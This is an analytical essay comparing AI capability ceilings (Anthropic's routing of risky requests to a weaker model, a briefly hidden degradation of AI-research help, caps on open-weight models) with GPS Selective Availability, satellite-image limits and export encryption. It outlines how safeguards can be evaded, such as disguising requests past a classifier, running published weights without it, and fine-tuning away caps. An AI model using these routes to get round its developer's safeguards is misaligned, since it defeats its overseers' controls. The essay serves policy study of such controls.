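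Anthropic kept the division when it updated both models in September. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 remains limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic reports in the system card that both new models match or exceed Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. The model behind the public service was therefore at least as good at hacking as the one Anthropic had reserved for selected users in June, and only the software around it keeps most of that ability from ordinary customers.

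### The hidden limit on AI research

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, invisible to users, on requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic said it added the restriction because recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, but without enforcement, the companies most willing to break that rule would gain the most.

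Anthropic told users when a safeguard took effect for biology, cybersecurity or attempts at distillation. For AI research, the original system card stated that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user", in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes two of the methods. One altered the user's prompt before it reached the model. The other used steering vectors, sets of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations as it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.

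Anthropic had therefore disclosed the general practice in a 319-page document, but would not have told users when they were receiving a worse answer. An engineer with a failing training run could not have known whether Fable 5 had misunderstood the problem or Anthropic had weakened the model's advice. A researcher testing Fable 5 on AI engineering would have unknowingly recorded a score below its real ability. Secrecy does have one practical advantage, which is that people trying to get around a limit learn less if they can't tell when they have hit it.

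Anthropic ended the secrecy after two days. On 11 June it issued a revised *System Card* (2026) with a list of changes. According to that list, the AI research safeguard now sends the request to an Opus model and no longer differs in kind from the other safeguards on Fable 5. According to thezvi, users now always see the switch, and Anthropic made the change after a strong negative reaction. The ceiling remains, so users still cannot get Fable 5's full ability for this kind of work.

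### Why routing works only on a server

Routing means sending some requests to a weaker model. When a request reaches the company's servers, a classifier (a program trained to recognise certain kinds of text) estimates how likely the request is to be dangerous. The weaker model answers if the estimate is above a set threshold, and the strong model answers otherwise.

The classifier's threshold involves a trade-off, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are dangerous, and the classifier catches 99% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It then diverts 990 dangerous requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of the diverted requests are harmless. A higher threshold might reduce the share of harmless requests flagged to 0.5%, but also reduce the share of dangerous ones caught to 90%. Roughly 15,000 fewer harmless requests would be diverted,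 but 100 dangerous requests would reach the strong model instead of 10.

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said it had deliberately made its safeguards cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests. Those requests go to Opus 4.8, so a biology student whose question triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a capable model. Dangerous requests that the safeguards catch go to Opus 4.8 too, so the ceiling depends on that model's ability and its own safeguards.

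A request that gets past the classifier receives the strong model's full ability, so the recovery fraction R goes from 0 to 1 for that request without any training. The recovery cost is the effort of disguising the request. But the company can retrain the classifier to catch similar attempts. It can also change how the limit works at any time, as Anthropic did when it replaced the hidden safeguard on Fable 5 with a visible switch to an Opus model. Governments can also act through the company's control over access to the model. Porteous and Kaplan recount that the US Commerce Department suddenly placed export controls on Fable and lifted them 19 days later. Such controls would have had little effect on a model that people abroad had already downloaded.

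If Anthropic published Fable 5 for download with Opus 4.8 and the classifier, a user could run Fable 5 alone, because its weights do not need the classifier to produce an answer. Users could also ignore steering vectors if they came as a separate program. Anthropic could write the vectors' effect permanently into the published weights, but users could then train those weights further. If Anthropic published only Opus 4.8, the ceiling would hold because Anthropic would be withholding the stronger model.

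A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also set different limits for different customers. Anthropic can offer one model to the public as Fable and to a vetted security team as Mythos because it knows which account each request comes from. A downloaded model works the same way for everyone who has it, so MiniMax needs two sets of weights for its planned releases, a weakened M4 for the public and a Cyber version for selected researchers. The limits on the public version have to be built into its weights.

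## How was the civilian GPS signal degraded, and how did users restore it?

From 1990 to 2000 the United States imposed a capability ceiling on civilian users of the Global Positioning System (GPS), its network of navigation satellites. Anyone could receive the civilian signal, but the Department of Defense added an error that made civilian positions wrong by up to about 100 metres. By the mid-1990s surveyors, shipping companies and several government agencies could remove the error, and some of them got more accurate positions than an ordinary military receiver gave. The United States also encrypted the military signal, and kept it encrypted after it stopped adding the error to the civilian one.

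### Finding a position from travel times

Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite, called the range. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds makes the range wrong by 30 metres. A receiver with a perfect clock could find its position from three ranges, but real receivers have cheap clocks, so they use a fourth satellite to work out the clock error too.

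A GPS receiver measures the signal's travel time by generating its own copy of the satellite's code and shifting it in time until the two line up. As Porteous and Kaplan explain, the civilian C/A ("coarse acquisition") code repeats every millisecond and has only about a thousand possible alignments, so a receiver can try them all in a fraction of a second. The military's P-code ("precision code") repeats once a week and has roughly 6 trillion possible alignments. Military receivers therefore usually locked on to the C/A code first and used it to find their place in the P-code.

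The designers expected the civilian signal, the C/A code, to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military code to about 10. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller difference, according to the National Research Council's study *The Global Positioning System* (1995). Because the civilian signal was more accurate than planned, the Pentagon needed to limit it deliberately. In the late 1970s a report by the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilians to an accuracy of 300 to 500 metres. The Pentagon set the civilian standard at 500 metres, then relaxed it to 100 in 1983.

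### An added error and an encrypted code

The Pentagon switched on the added error, called Selective Availability, on 25 March 1990. One part, "dither", varied the timing of the satellites' clocks, and the other, "epsilon", put false orbit information into the broadcast. Military receivers held keys that let them remove both. The operators could adjust the size of the error or set it to zero.

The other restriction, Anti-Spoofing, encrypted the P-code, turning it into P(Y). Encryption stops an enemy from feeding false signals to military receivers. It also shuts out any receiver without a key, because the receiver cannot generate the code it needs to match against the signal. Selective Availability, by contrast, only added error to a signal that civilians could still use.

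The usual figures for the two services, 100 metres for civilians and 16 for the military, measure different things. The civilian figure is "2 drms", or twice the root mean square of the horizontal error:

2 drms = 2 × √(average of d²),

where d is the horizontal distance between the true position and the one the receiver gives. About 95% of positions fall within that radius. The military figure is the "spherical error probable", the radius of a sphere that contains only half of the positions, measured in three dimensions. Porteous and Kaplan compare 101.2 metres with 16.4 without giving either definition, which suggests a sixfold gap.

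Measured the same way, the civilian error was closer to five times the military error. The National Research Council gives 2 drms figures of 100 metres for civilians with Selective Availability, 30 metres for civilians without it, and 21 metres for the military. Selective Availability accounted for 70 of the 79 metres between the two services.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Differential correction removes the error with the help of a second receiver at a known location. For one satellite, let r be the true range, e the error in the signal, and m the range that a receiver measures. Leaving aside the receiver's own clock error, which the fourth satellite takes care of,

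m = r + e.

An ordinary user knows only m and cannot separate the two parts. The operator of a reference station at a surveyed point A also knows r, by calculating the distance from A to the satellite's broadcast position. The operator can therefore find the error, e = m_A − r_A, and send it out by radio. A user at a nearby point B subtracts it:

m_B − e ≈ r_B.

Suppose dither shifts a satellite's clock by 200 nanoseconds, which adds 60 metres to every range measured from it. The station is 21,000,000 metres from the satellite but measures 21,000,060, so it broadcasts a correction of 60 metres. A ship 40 kilometres away measures 21,015,061 metres and subtracts 60 to get 21,015,001. Its true range is 21,015,000 metres, so the correction reduces its error from 61 metres to 1. The remaining metre comes from noise in the ship's receiver and small differences in the air the two signals crossed.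 The ship repeats this for each satellite, since each has its own error, and then calculates its position from the corrected ranges.

The station's operator needs an accurate survey of the antenna's position, but not the military key or any knowledge of how the Pentagon generated the error. On the network that the US government later built for land and sea users, antenna positions were typically accurate to a few centimetres, according to the Turner-Fairbank Highway Research Center's *How NDGPS Works*. Making the error larger would not have helped the Pentagon much, because the station would have measured it and broadcast a larger correction.

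By 1995 several commercial and government systems routinely achieved accuracies approaching 1 metre despite Selective Availability. Adapted to errors, where lower is better, the recovery fraction R is the reduction in error divided by the error that the restriction added. This gives R = (100 − 1) / (100 − 30), or about 1.4. R exceeds 1 because the correction also removes natural errors unrelated to Selective Availability, such as real clock drift and atmospheric delays.

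Corrections become less accurate as the distance between the two receivers grows. A false orbit shifts the satellite's apparent position, and receivers far apart are at different angles to that shift. The mismatch is roughly the orbit error multiplied by the distance between the receivers and divided by the distance to the satellite. For an orbit error of 100 metres, two receivers would disagree by at most about half a metre if they were 100 kilometres apart, and about 5 metres if they were 1,000 kilometres apart. Distance doesn't affect the clock error, which is the same for all receivers.

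Corrections also become outdated because dither keeps changing. If the range error is growing by half a metre per second, a ten-second-old correction is off by 5 metres. Stations therefore also broadcast the error's rate of change, so that receivers can project the error forward for a few seconds. This projection doesn't account for changes in the rate itself. If the rate changes by 0.01 metres per second every second, the projection is off by half a metre after ten seconds and by 4.5 metres after thirty.

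Without dither, corrections would last much longer. The National Research Council took a satellite clock that is stable to 5 parts in 10^13 and asked how long its drift would need to add 0.2 metres to a range:

0.2 / (3 × 10^8 × 5 × 10^−13) ≈ 1,333 seconds,

or about 22 minutes. So Selective Availability did make restoration more expensive, since stations had to send updates far more often.

### Surveyors, subscribers and the aviation authority

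Surveyors wanted accuracy better than a metre, and they got it by measuring the radio wave that carries the code. One cycle of the wave is only 19 centimetres long, compared with about 300 metres for one element of the C/A code, so a receiver that measures its place within a cycle can be accurate to about a centimetre. Because every cycle looks the same, the receiver also has to work out how many whole cycles lie between it and the satellite. It does this by comparing its measurements with those of a reference receiver, which also cancels the Selective Availability error.

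Surveyors were the first to use some of these methods, according to *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study for the White House by the research organisation RAND. GPS suited them even when few satellites were in orbit, because they could wait for enough to come into view. It also cost a fifth to a tenth as much as conventional surveying. Some survey receivers could make partial use of the encrypted P(Y) code without knowing the code. The satellites sent it on two frequencies, and a receiver could compare the two signals to measure how much the upper atmosphere delayed them.

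Other users could buy corrections by subscription. A market study by Dyment (1995), in *Report From Mr. Michael Dyment, Booz Allen & Hamilton*, listed services accurate to about a metre for $50 to $150 a month, and to about 2 centimetres for $250 to $500. Dyment expected the largest markets to rely on corrections for as long as Selective Availability stayed on. RAND suggested that the policy may have pushed some users towards these services because their work needed better than 100-metre accuracy.

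The federal government also paid for corrections. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, awarded a $475 million contract for its Wide Area Augmentation System. Reference stations around the country send their measurements to master stations, which calculate corrections and broadcast them to aircraft through satellites. The system calculates each satellite's orbit error separately, which solves most of the distance problem. The Coast Guard and the Army Corps of Engineers were also planning networks to correct the error that the Pentagon had added.

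By 2000 the Department of Transportation was investing $100 to $120 million a year in such systems, while the Pentagon spent about $500 million a year on GPS itself, according to officials in the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000). Not all of the transportation money went on undoing Selective Availability, because aircraft also need a prompt warning when a satellite fails. The National Research Council found that the FAA would have needed an extra system for that even without Selective Availability. Accuracy consistently better than 2 to 5 metres still requires differential correction, according to Penn State's *Differential GPS (DGPS)*.

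### Whether the error still protected anyone

The Pentagon knew about differential correction and still defended Selective Availability. Its officials argued that most adversaries would use the uncorrected civilian signal because corrections took more effort and skill. They also argued that US forces could jam or destroy correction stations in a war.

The National Research Council's committee was not persuaded, because it expected that any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also buy or build a reference station. A station takes less than an hour to install and can transmit in short, faint bursts that are hard to detect. Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, had no deliberate error and was nearly complete. RAND added that attacking civilian stations before a war began would be difficult, since ships and aircraft might depend on them for safety and some stations would be in neutral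 countries.

The committee also pointed out that a signal degraded to 100 metres was still accurate enough to deliver chemical or biological weapons against a city. RAND likewise concluded that the civilian signal already gave an attacker most of the benefit of GPS, and that turning Selective Availability on or off would not significantly change American plans for missile defence.

The two studies nevertheless disagreed about whether to keep Selective Availability. The committee called continued reliance on it "a strategy that will ultimately fail", while RAND advised keeping it as an option until the military had demonstrated another way to deny GPS to an enemy.

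### Why it ended in May 2000

The Gulf War was the first large war in which American troops used GPS. When it began in 1991, the military had only 550 of its portable receivers, by Porteous and Kaplan's account. The Pentagon bought 10,000 commercial receivers from Trimble Navigation and 3,000 from Magellan Systems, and close to 90% of the receivers used in the war were commercial models. Porteous and Kaplan write that Selective Availability degraded the commercial receivers' accuracy, but both RAND and the National Research Council report that the Pentagon turned it off for the war. The Pentagon did so again for the initial operations in Haiti in 1994. Selective Availability was meant for such operations, but the Pentagon suspended it both times because its own troops needed the civilian signal.

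Commercial pressure against Selective Availability also grew. Dyment's study forecast that the North American market for GPS equipment and systems would total $42 billion over roughly 1994 to 2004 with the policy and $64 billion without it. The $22 billion difference depended on assumptions about how many new buyers better accuracy would attract, but it gave the industry an estimate of what the policy might be costing it.

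The U.S. Congress' *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless the Secretary of Defense submitted a plan that included other ways to deny GPS to hostile forces. In March 1996, President Clinton directed the Pentagon to stop using Selective Availability by 2006.

The military replaced degrading the civilian signal with jamming, which drowns out the satellites' faint signal with a stronger one on the same frequency. Jamming blocks GPS in a chosen area without affecting it elsewhere. At the White House briefing, Assistant Secretary of Defense Arthur Money agreed that the military could deny GPS in the Balkans without affecting users in Frankfurt or Athens. Jamming also defeats differential correction, which works only while the receiver can pick up the satellites' signal.

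Jamming the civilian signal did create a problem for American forces. The civilian and military codes share a central frequency, so a strong jammer could drown out both, and military receivers usually needed the civilian code to find the military one. The National Research Council wanted new receivers that could find the encrypted code directly. The Pentagon later developed M-code, a military signal that puts its power on either side of the central frequency and so avoids most of the jamming.

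Money said the military completed the final convincing test of its jamming ability around February 2000. In a memo on 28 April, since declassified (Clinton Presidential Library, 2026), the president's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, and science adviser, Neal Lane, recommended ending Selective Availability. They quoted Defense Secretary William Cohen's view that it had "minimal military utility". They also hoped that better civilian GPS would discourage Europe from building a rival system, Galileo, which Europe later built anyway. At the briefing three days after the memo, another official told reporters that foreign systems were not really a driver of the decision.

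The Air Force set the error to zero on the night of 1 May with what Money called "essentially a software fix". The accuracy of existing receivers worldwide improved from about 100 metres to 10 or 20 without any change to the equipment. Clinton's order kept the encryption running and required the Pentagon to preserve its ability to restore Selective Availability. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, giving up that option for the future.

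### How well the comparison with AI holds

Porteous and Kaplan published their argument in September 2026, two months after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Porteous and Kaplan argue that engineers could have foreseen the failure of Selective Availability, because it added predictable errors to a signal that everyone still received. Encryption withheld the military signal entirely and was much harder to get around. They say that AI safeguards such as Anthropic's routing of some Fable requests to a weaker model take the same approach as Selective Availability.

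Degraded GPS is a poor analogy for Anthropic's software sending a request to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The degraded signal was the accurate signal with an error added, so users could recover the accurate signal by subtracting the error. An answer from Opus 4.8 contains nothing from Fable 5, so there is no error to subtract. Users can try to trick the classifier into letting a request through to Fable 5, but that is more like borrowing a military receiver than correcting a civilian one.

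An open-weight model is a better match for degraded GPS if its developer suppressed a capability after training, because the capability may still be in the weights. Even so, correcting GPS is easier than restoring a model. A GPS station's operators know its position, and the error they measure there applies to everyone nearby. A capped model can be wrong in a different way on every question, and finding the right answer to one chemistry problem doesn't directly supply the answer to the next. Fine-tuning works as a correction only if training on a few known answers restores many others, which depends on how the developer imposed the cap.

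GPS encryption has no close equivalent among open-weight models. Every antenna in view of a satellite received the P(Y) code, but the code was useless without a key. A computer needs usable weights to run a model, so anyone who can run an open-weight model already has everything in it. A developer could encrypt part of a model and give the key to approved users, but that part would then be withheld from everyone else. The success of GPS encryption is therefore an argument for keeping strong models private, and gives little reason to trust a ceiling built into published weights.

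GPS and open models differ even more in how much control remains after release. GPS had a single operator, which could vary the error from second to second, suspend it for a war and restore it afterwards. People who corrected the signal had to keep a station running and constantly send out updates. Released weights don't change, so a developer can loosen a cap later by publishing a stronger version but can't tighten it on copies already released. Anyone trying to remove the cap can work on the same file for as long as they like, and if they succeed, they can publish a restored model that never needs updating.

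An AI developer can train a separate public model without the dangerous material. The Air Force had no equivalent option. The same satellites served soldiers and civilians, so they had to carry accurate clocks and broadcast signals from which military receivers could recover the true time.

Jamming has no obvious counterpart for a model that runs on a private computer. Porteous and Kaplan propose "targeted denial" for AI, by which they mean checking who customers are, refusing service to known bad actors and monitoring use. Those measures need a company between the user and the model. Porteous and Kaplan also acknowledge that no single office controls AI, that more than a dozen developers are not far behind the leaders, and that models improve almost every month, whereas GPS changed little for over a decade.

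Defenders of Selective Availability still consider it a limited success because it restrained misuse while the military prepared something better. The timing supports them to some extent, since the Pentagon kept the restriction for ten years and dropped it within months of proving that it could jam GPS locally. But for the second half of that period, anyone willing to pay for corrections could get around it. It is also hard to tell whether the error ever stopped an attack. The strongest argument for the restriction is that it may have held back less capable adversaries when the United States had no good alternative.

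The delay was useful because the Pentagon was responsible for both the restriction and its replacement, and had a budget to develop the latter. Porteous and Kaplan complain that research into more durable controls on AI proceeds "on the budget and timescale of a side project". A company that caps an open-weight model may gain some time, but nobody is responsible for using that time to build the equivalent of a jammer.

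## What happened to other deliberately weakened civilian technologies?

The United States also limited the sharpness of commercial satellite images, published only a coarse version of its best map of the world's terrain, and made American companies weaken the encryption in software they exported. It later relaxed or dropped all three limits. The image limits ended mainly because of foreign competition. The government released the terrain data to help other countries prepare for climate change, and software companies campaigned against the encryption rules because they feared losing sales abroad. The weak encryption was still endangering ordinary users 15 years after the government stopped requiring it.

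### How much a satellite image shows

Regulators measure the detail in a satellite image by its ground sample distance, which is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 0.5 metres, each pixel covers 0.25 square metres, so a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up about 32 pixels. Halving the distance to 0.25 metres quadruples the number of pixels, to about 130. An analyst can probably tell a car from a lorry with 32 pixels, and may start to see the windscreen and bonnet with 130.

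Until June 2014, American companies could not sell satellite images sharper than 0.5 metres per pixel to ordinary customers. DigitalGlobe, the main American seller, had satellites that could take sharper images, but it had to degrade those images before selling them, according to *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*. Its GeoEye-1 satellite could photograph the ground at 0.41 metres per pixel. A car that covers about 48 pixels at that resolution covers about 32 at 0.5 metres, so the limit removed about a third of the pixels.

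In May 2013, DigitalGlobe asked the Commerce Department to relax the limit, which required it to make its images coarser, at 0.5 metres. *DigitalGlobe cleared to sell sharpest images to all buyers* (Clark, 2014) reports that the company pointed to foreign governments' plans for sharper satellites. DigitalGlobe's main rival, Airbus, had satellites that resolved only 0.7 metres, but it resampled the images and sold them at 0.5 metres. Resampling calculates new pixels from existing ones, so it nearly doubled the number of pixels without adding any measurements.

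The department lowered the limit to 0.25 metres, so DigitalGlobe could immediately sell what its existing satellites recorded. It could sell 0.31-metre images from its next satellite, WorldView-3, starting six months after its launch, which was due in August. After that, the limit no longer restricted any of the company's satellites. India and Japan had announced satellites at least as sharp, but Airbus's sharpest images were still 0.7 metres. The government gave way to commercial pressure before foreign sellers had caught up.

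### Images of Israel

In 1996 Congress set a separate limit for Israel through the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, part of the 1997 defence authorisation act. American companies may sell satellite images of Israel only if the images are no more detailed than those "available from commercial sources", which the government takes to mean foreign ones. In 1998 the government set the limit at 2 metres, at which a car covers about two pixels. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out to NPR that American territory has no such protection (Michigan Public, 2023).

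The amendment ties the limit to what others already offer, as the 2025 export rule on closed AI models did, so the Commerce Department has to find out what foreign companies sell. In a 2018 review, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which licenses private satellites for the department, found that images sharper than 2 metres were not "readily and consistently available" from abroad in sufficient quantities, and it kept the limit (NOAA 2018).

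Two years later the agency checked again and reached the opposite conclusion. *Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020) reports that 12 companies in eight foreign countries had satellites that could take images with a resolution finer than 2 metres. The agency approached 16 operators and resellers. Five would sell such images of Israel, seven would not, and four gave no clear answer. To check whether sellers were exaggerating their images' resolution, the agency also obtained 12 samples and had each analysed twice, independently. The measured resolution differed from the advertised figure by an average of only 5.8 centimetres.

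The sharpest sample had a resolution of 0.4 metres, and the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) made that the new limit for American images of Israel. A car in one of these images could now cover about 51 pixels instead of two. A few foreign companies were selling sharper images or would soon, but the department did not think customers could get them reliably enough to count as commercially available.

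Brothers also noted that the limit had never applied to resellers in the United States, because the law licenses satellite operators. An American shop could legally sell a foreign company's sharp image of Israel even though an American satellite company could not sell its own. But the archaeologist Fradley (2020) writes in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* that the limit directly affected his project's work in the region, and that he and his late colleague Andrea Zerbini campaigned to change it.

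The 2020 review is a useful precedent for measuring marginal risk. Officials asked sellers what they would supply, obtained samples and measured them. A government that wanted to base a limit on open-weight models on what people can already download could test rival models in a similar way, and more easily, because it could download them itself.

### The 2020 licensing rules

NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) applied similar reasoning to satellites in general. In 1992 there were no private imaging satellites. By 2020 more than 40 foreign countries had imaging systems, and the agency conceded that American restrictions might have encouraged some of this competition by driving companies abroad. It gave the example of radar, which works at night and through cloud. American companies could not sell radar images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign companies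 sold them at 0.24 metres. Loosening the American limit to match would still leave American companies "no better than tied for first place", since foreign companies could then move ahead again.

The new rules sort satellites by what competitors offer. A Tier 1 satellite collects data that customers can already get from sources outside American control, and its owner faces only the minimum legal conditions. A Tier 2 satellite has only American competitors. Its owner must also obey temporary government orders to stop collecting or distributing images, because such orders can work when every supplier is American. A Tier 3 satellite can do something no other satellite on the market can, and the Defense and State Departments may request further limits on it.

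DeepSeek's three levels, from its policy of December 2026, follow much the same pattern, with the weakest conditions for models that add least to what is already available. The American satellite rules also put expiry dates on the extra limits for Tier 3 satellites. Each limit lasts one year, and the department that wants it can extend it twice with a good enough case. After three years, only a request from the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State can keep it in force. The agency said these limits were meant to give the government time to adapt its operations to the new technology. The rules therefore make particular departments justify each delay, which none of the American proposals for capping open-weight models has done.

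The first limits of this kind expired in July 2023. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* reports that the agency removed 39 of them, including all limits on one common type of radar. SpaceNews reported that the company Umbra could then sell radar images at a resolution of 16 centimetres instead of 25.

Washington still had influence over commercial satellite images during the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran. In March two American companies, Planet Labs and Vantor, delayed or restricted images of the Middle East. Both told reporters that no government had ordered this (The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*). In April Planet said it would withhold new images indefinitely at the US government's request and release them case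 by case (Kurdistan24, *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict*). *Breaking Orbital Silence* (SatNews, 2026) reported in July that Planet had restored access. But on 30 November *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (Euronews, 2026) still described satellite images of the war as withheld at Washington's request.

Withholding the images hurt journalists and human rights groups, who had used them to investigate strikes on civilians. Some newsrooms turned to coarser public images from Europe's Copernicus satellites. According to Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026), careful analysis of these images sometimes gives equivalent information, partly because the satellites photograph the same places more often. Researchers at Oregon State University, for example, used Copernicus radar data to estimate earthquake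 damage in Venezuela.

Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* describes leaked documents, obtained by the Financial Times, indicating that Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a Chinese-built satellite in 2024 and used it to watch American bases. China's foreign ministry denies that its commercial satellites had any link to Iranian strikes. If the documents are genuine, Iran had another source of images, and the restrictions hindered researchers more than the military opponent they were aimed at. The restrictions may still have kept images from groups with fewer other sources.

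### Whether software can put the detail back

A customer who wants more detail than a satellite company will sell can try to recover it from several images of the same place. Suppose four neighbouring strips of ground, each 0.25 metres wide, have brightnesses of 20, 80, 60 and 40. A camera with 0.5-metre pixels averages them in pairs and records 50 and 50, so the ground looks uniform. On the satellite's next pass, the pixels happen to fall 0.25 metres further along, and one of them averages the second and third strips to 70, so the customer can tell that the brightness varies.

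The two images together can reveal the pattern. Suppose the analyst knows that the first strip has a brightness of 20 because it is the edge of a wide, even road. The other three follow in turn:

second strip = 2 × 50 − 20 = 80

third strip = 2 × 70 − 80 = 60

fourth strip = 2 × 50 − 60 = 40.

The detail is real because the second image measured the ground again, in a different position. In the terms of the data-processing inequality, the second image is outside information, W. But the method is sensitive to errors. If the first pixel had been 51 instead of 50, the three strips would have been 82, 58 and 42. More images help to average out such errors, but the scene must stay the same between passes, so the method can't sharpen a car that has moved. A seller can also prevent much of the sharpening by blurring each image thoroughly before shrinking it, because every copy then lacks the same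 fine detail.

Satellite operators use a related technique themselves. The operator of South Korea's KOMPSAT-3A processes overlapping measurements with a native resolution of 0.54 metres into images at 0.40 metres, according to NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering Q2 2023* (2023). The rule on Israel covers processed images too. *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), bars a licensed company from distributing any product derived from its satellites that is finer than the limit. But the rule applies to licence holders, so it does not cover a customer who combines several images at home.

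A neural network that sharpens a single image has much less information. In the example above, it would have only the two pixels of 50. The strips could have been 20, 80, 60 and 40, or 80, 20, 30 and 70, or 50 throughout. Nothing in the image distinguishes these possibilities, so the network produces whichever most resembles the sharp images in its training data. This often works for roofs and road markings, which look much alike everywhere. The result is poor evidence of whether a particular lorry is carrying a missile, because the output of a network trained mostly on ordinary lorries will tend to show an ordinary lorry, with false detail that looks as sharp as true detail.

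Attempts to restore a capped AI model can go wrong in the same way. Fine-tuning on a few expert answers may teach a model to write like a chemist without teaching it the chemistry it lacks. Anyone measuring a recovery fraction therefore has to check that the restored model's answers are correct, not just fluent and confident.

### The shuttle's map of the world

In February 2000 the space shuttle Endeavour used radar to measure the height of most of the world's land. NASA ran the mission with the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, part of the Defense Department. According to NASA's *Seeing Clearly Now*, the two agencies agreed to give researchers heights at 90-metre intervals for places outside the United States, and to make some of that data public. They released the full version, with heights at intervals of about 30 metres, only for the United States. Detailed terrain maps have military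 uses, such as guiding low-flying missiles.

A square 90 metres across contains nine squares 30 metres across, so the public received one height for every nine the government had. The lost detail matters most for narrow features. If each figure is the average height of its square, a flood bank 20 metres wide and 5 metres high raises the figure for a 90-metre square by only 20/90 × 5, or about 1.1 metres. It raises the figure for a 30-metre square by about 3.3 metres. Someone using the coarse map to predict a flood might wrongly conclude that water would flow over the bank.

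Users could not recover the missing heights from the coarse map. They could draw smooth slopes between the published points, but they could not tell whether a bank or a gully lay between them. GPS users had been able to measure the added error at a known location and subtract it everywhere nearby. Map users could not use a survey of one hillside to work out the heights on the next, so they could replace the withheld heights only by measuring the land again.

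On 23 September 2014, the White House announced at a United Nations climate summit that it would release the full shuttle elevation data worldwide. NASA's *US Releases Enhanced Shuttle Land Elevation Data* explains that the more detailed maps would help local authorities plan for drought, landslides, flooding and storm surges. The government released data for most of Africa first. The US Geological Survey released data for the Western Hemisphere that December, according to its *More Global Topographic Data Aid Climate Change Research*.

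Neither restoration nor commercial pressure appears in the official account. The decision may have been easier because NASA and Japan's trade ministry had published a free 30-metre map of nearly all the world's land in 2009, made from pairs of satellite photographs. That map had more errors than the shuttle's, but it meant that 30-metre data was no longer secret. The limit lasted more than a decade because nobody could undo it from the published data and measuring the world again was expensive. An AI developer that publishes a smaller model and keeps its best one private relies on similar conditions, though rivals can train a comparable model much faster than NASA and Japan could make their map.

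### Forty-bit encryption

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption because its intelligence agencies wanted to be able to read foreign messages. Companies could easily get permission to export software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long. A key is the secret number needed to decode a message, and one of n bits has 2^n possible values. For 40 bits that is about 1.1 × 10^12. A computer that tests a billion keys a second needs

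2^40 / 10^9 ≈ 1,100 seconds

to try them all, or about 18 minutes. On average it finds the right one in half that time.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. A computer testing a billion keys a second would need about 2.3 years to try them all. An attacker who divided the search among a thousand such computers would finish in 20 hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. For a 128-bit key, which American customers could use, one computer testing a billion keys a second would need about 10^22 years.

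Users could sometimes restore weakened versions to full strength. Netscape's export browser contained the code for 128-bit encryption but used it only with certain approved websites, such as banks. Because the code was already there, an Australian program called Fortify for Netscape only had to alter the browser to use 128-bit encryption with any site that supported it. The browser resembled an AI model whose developer has suppressed a capability without removing it from the weights.

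Foreign software also undermined the limit, because the mathematics of strong encryption was public and programmers outside the United States could implement it. American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors with no benefit to security. The government raised the limit in stages and removed most of it for ordinary software in January 2000, after years of commercial pressure and legal challenges.

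### The weak modes that stayed behind

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two agree on an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s American websites had to support weak "export" methods as well as strong ones, so that customers with exported browsers could connect. Many websites kept the weak methods switched on after 2000, when hardly anyone needed them.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack on connections that used RSA, a standard way for a browser and website to agree on a key. An attacker who intercepted the connection could change the browser's opening message so that it appeared to come from an old export browser. The website then sent a weak 512-bit RSA key, which several browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could work out the matching private key and read the traffic, even though both the browser and the website supported strong encryption.

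Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described a similar attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It affected Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a key without sending it. The computers share a prime p and a base g. Each picks a secret number, a or b, and sends the remainder when g^a or g^b is divided by p. Each then raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret and divides by p, and both get the same remainder. With p = 23 and g = 5, secrets of 6 and 15 lead them to send 8 and 19, and both then calculate 2. An eavesdropper who sees only the 8 and 19 has to work out one of the secrets, which is trivial with a prime as small as 23 but extremely hard with a large enough one.

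The export rules had limited these primes to 512 bits. Breaking a connection took a long calculation, but most of it depended only on the prime and could be reused, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on the reusable part, after which they could break each connection in about a minute. That prime exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular websites.

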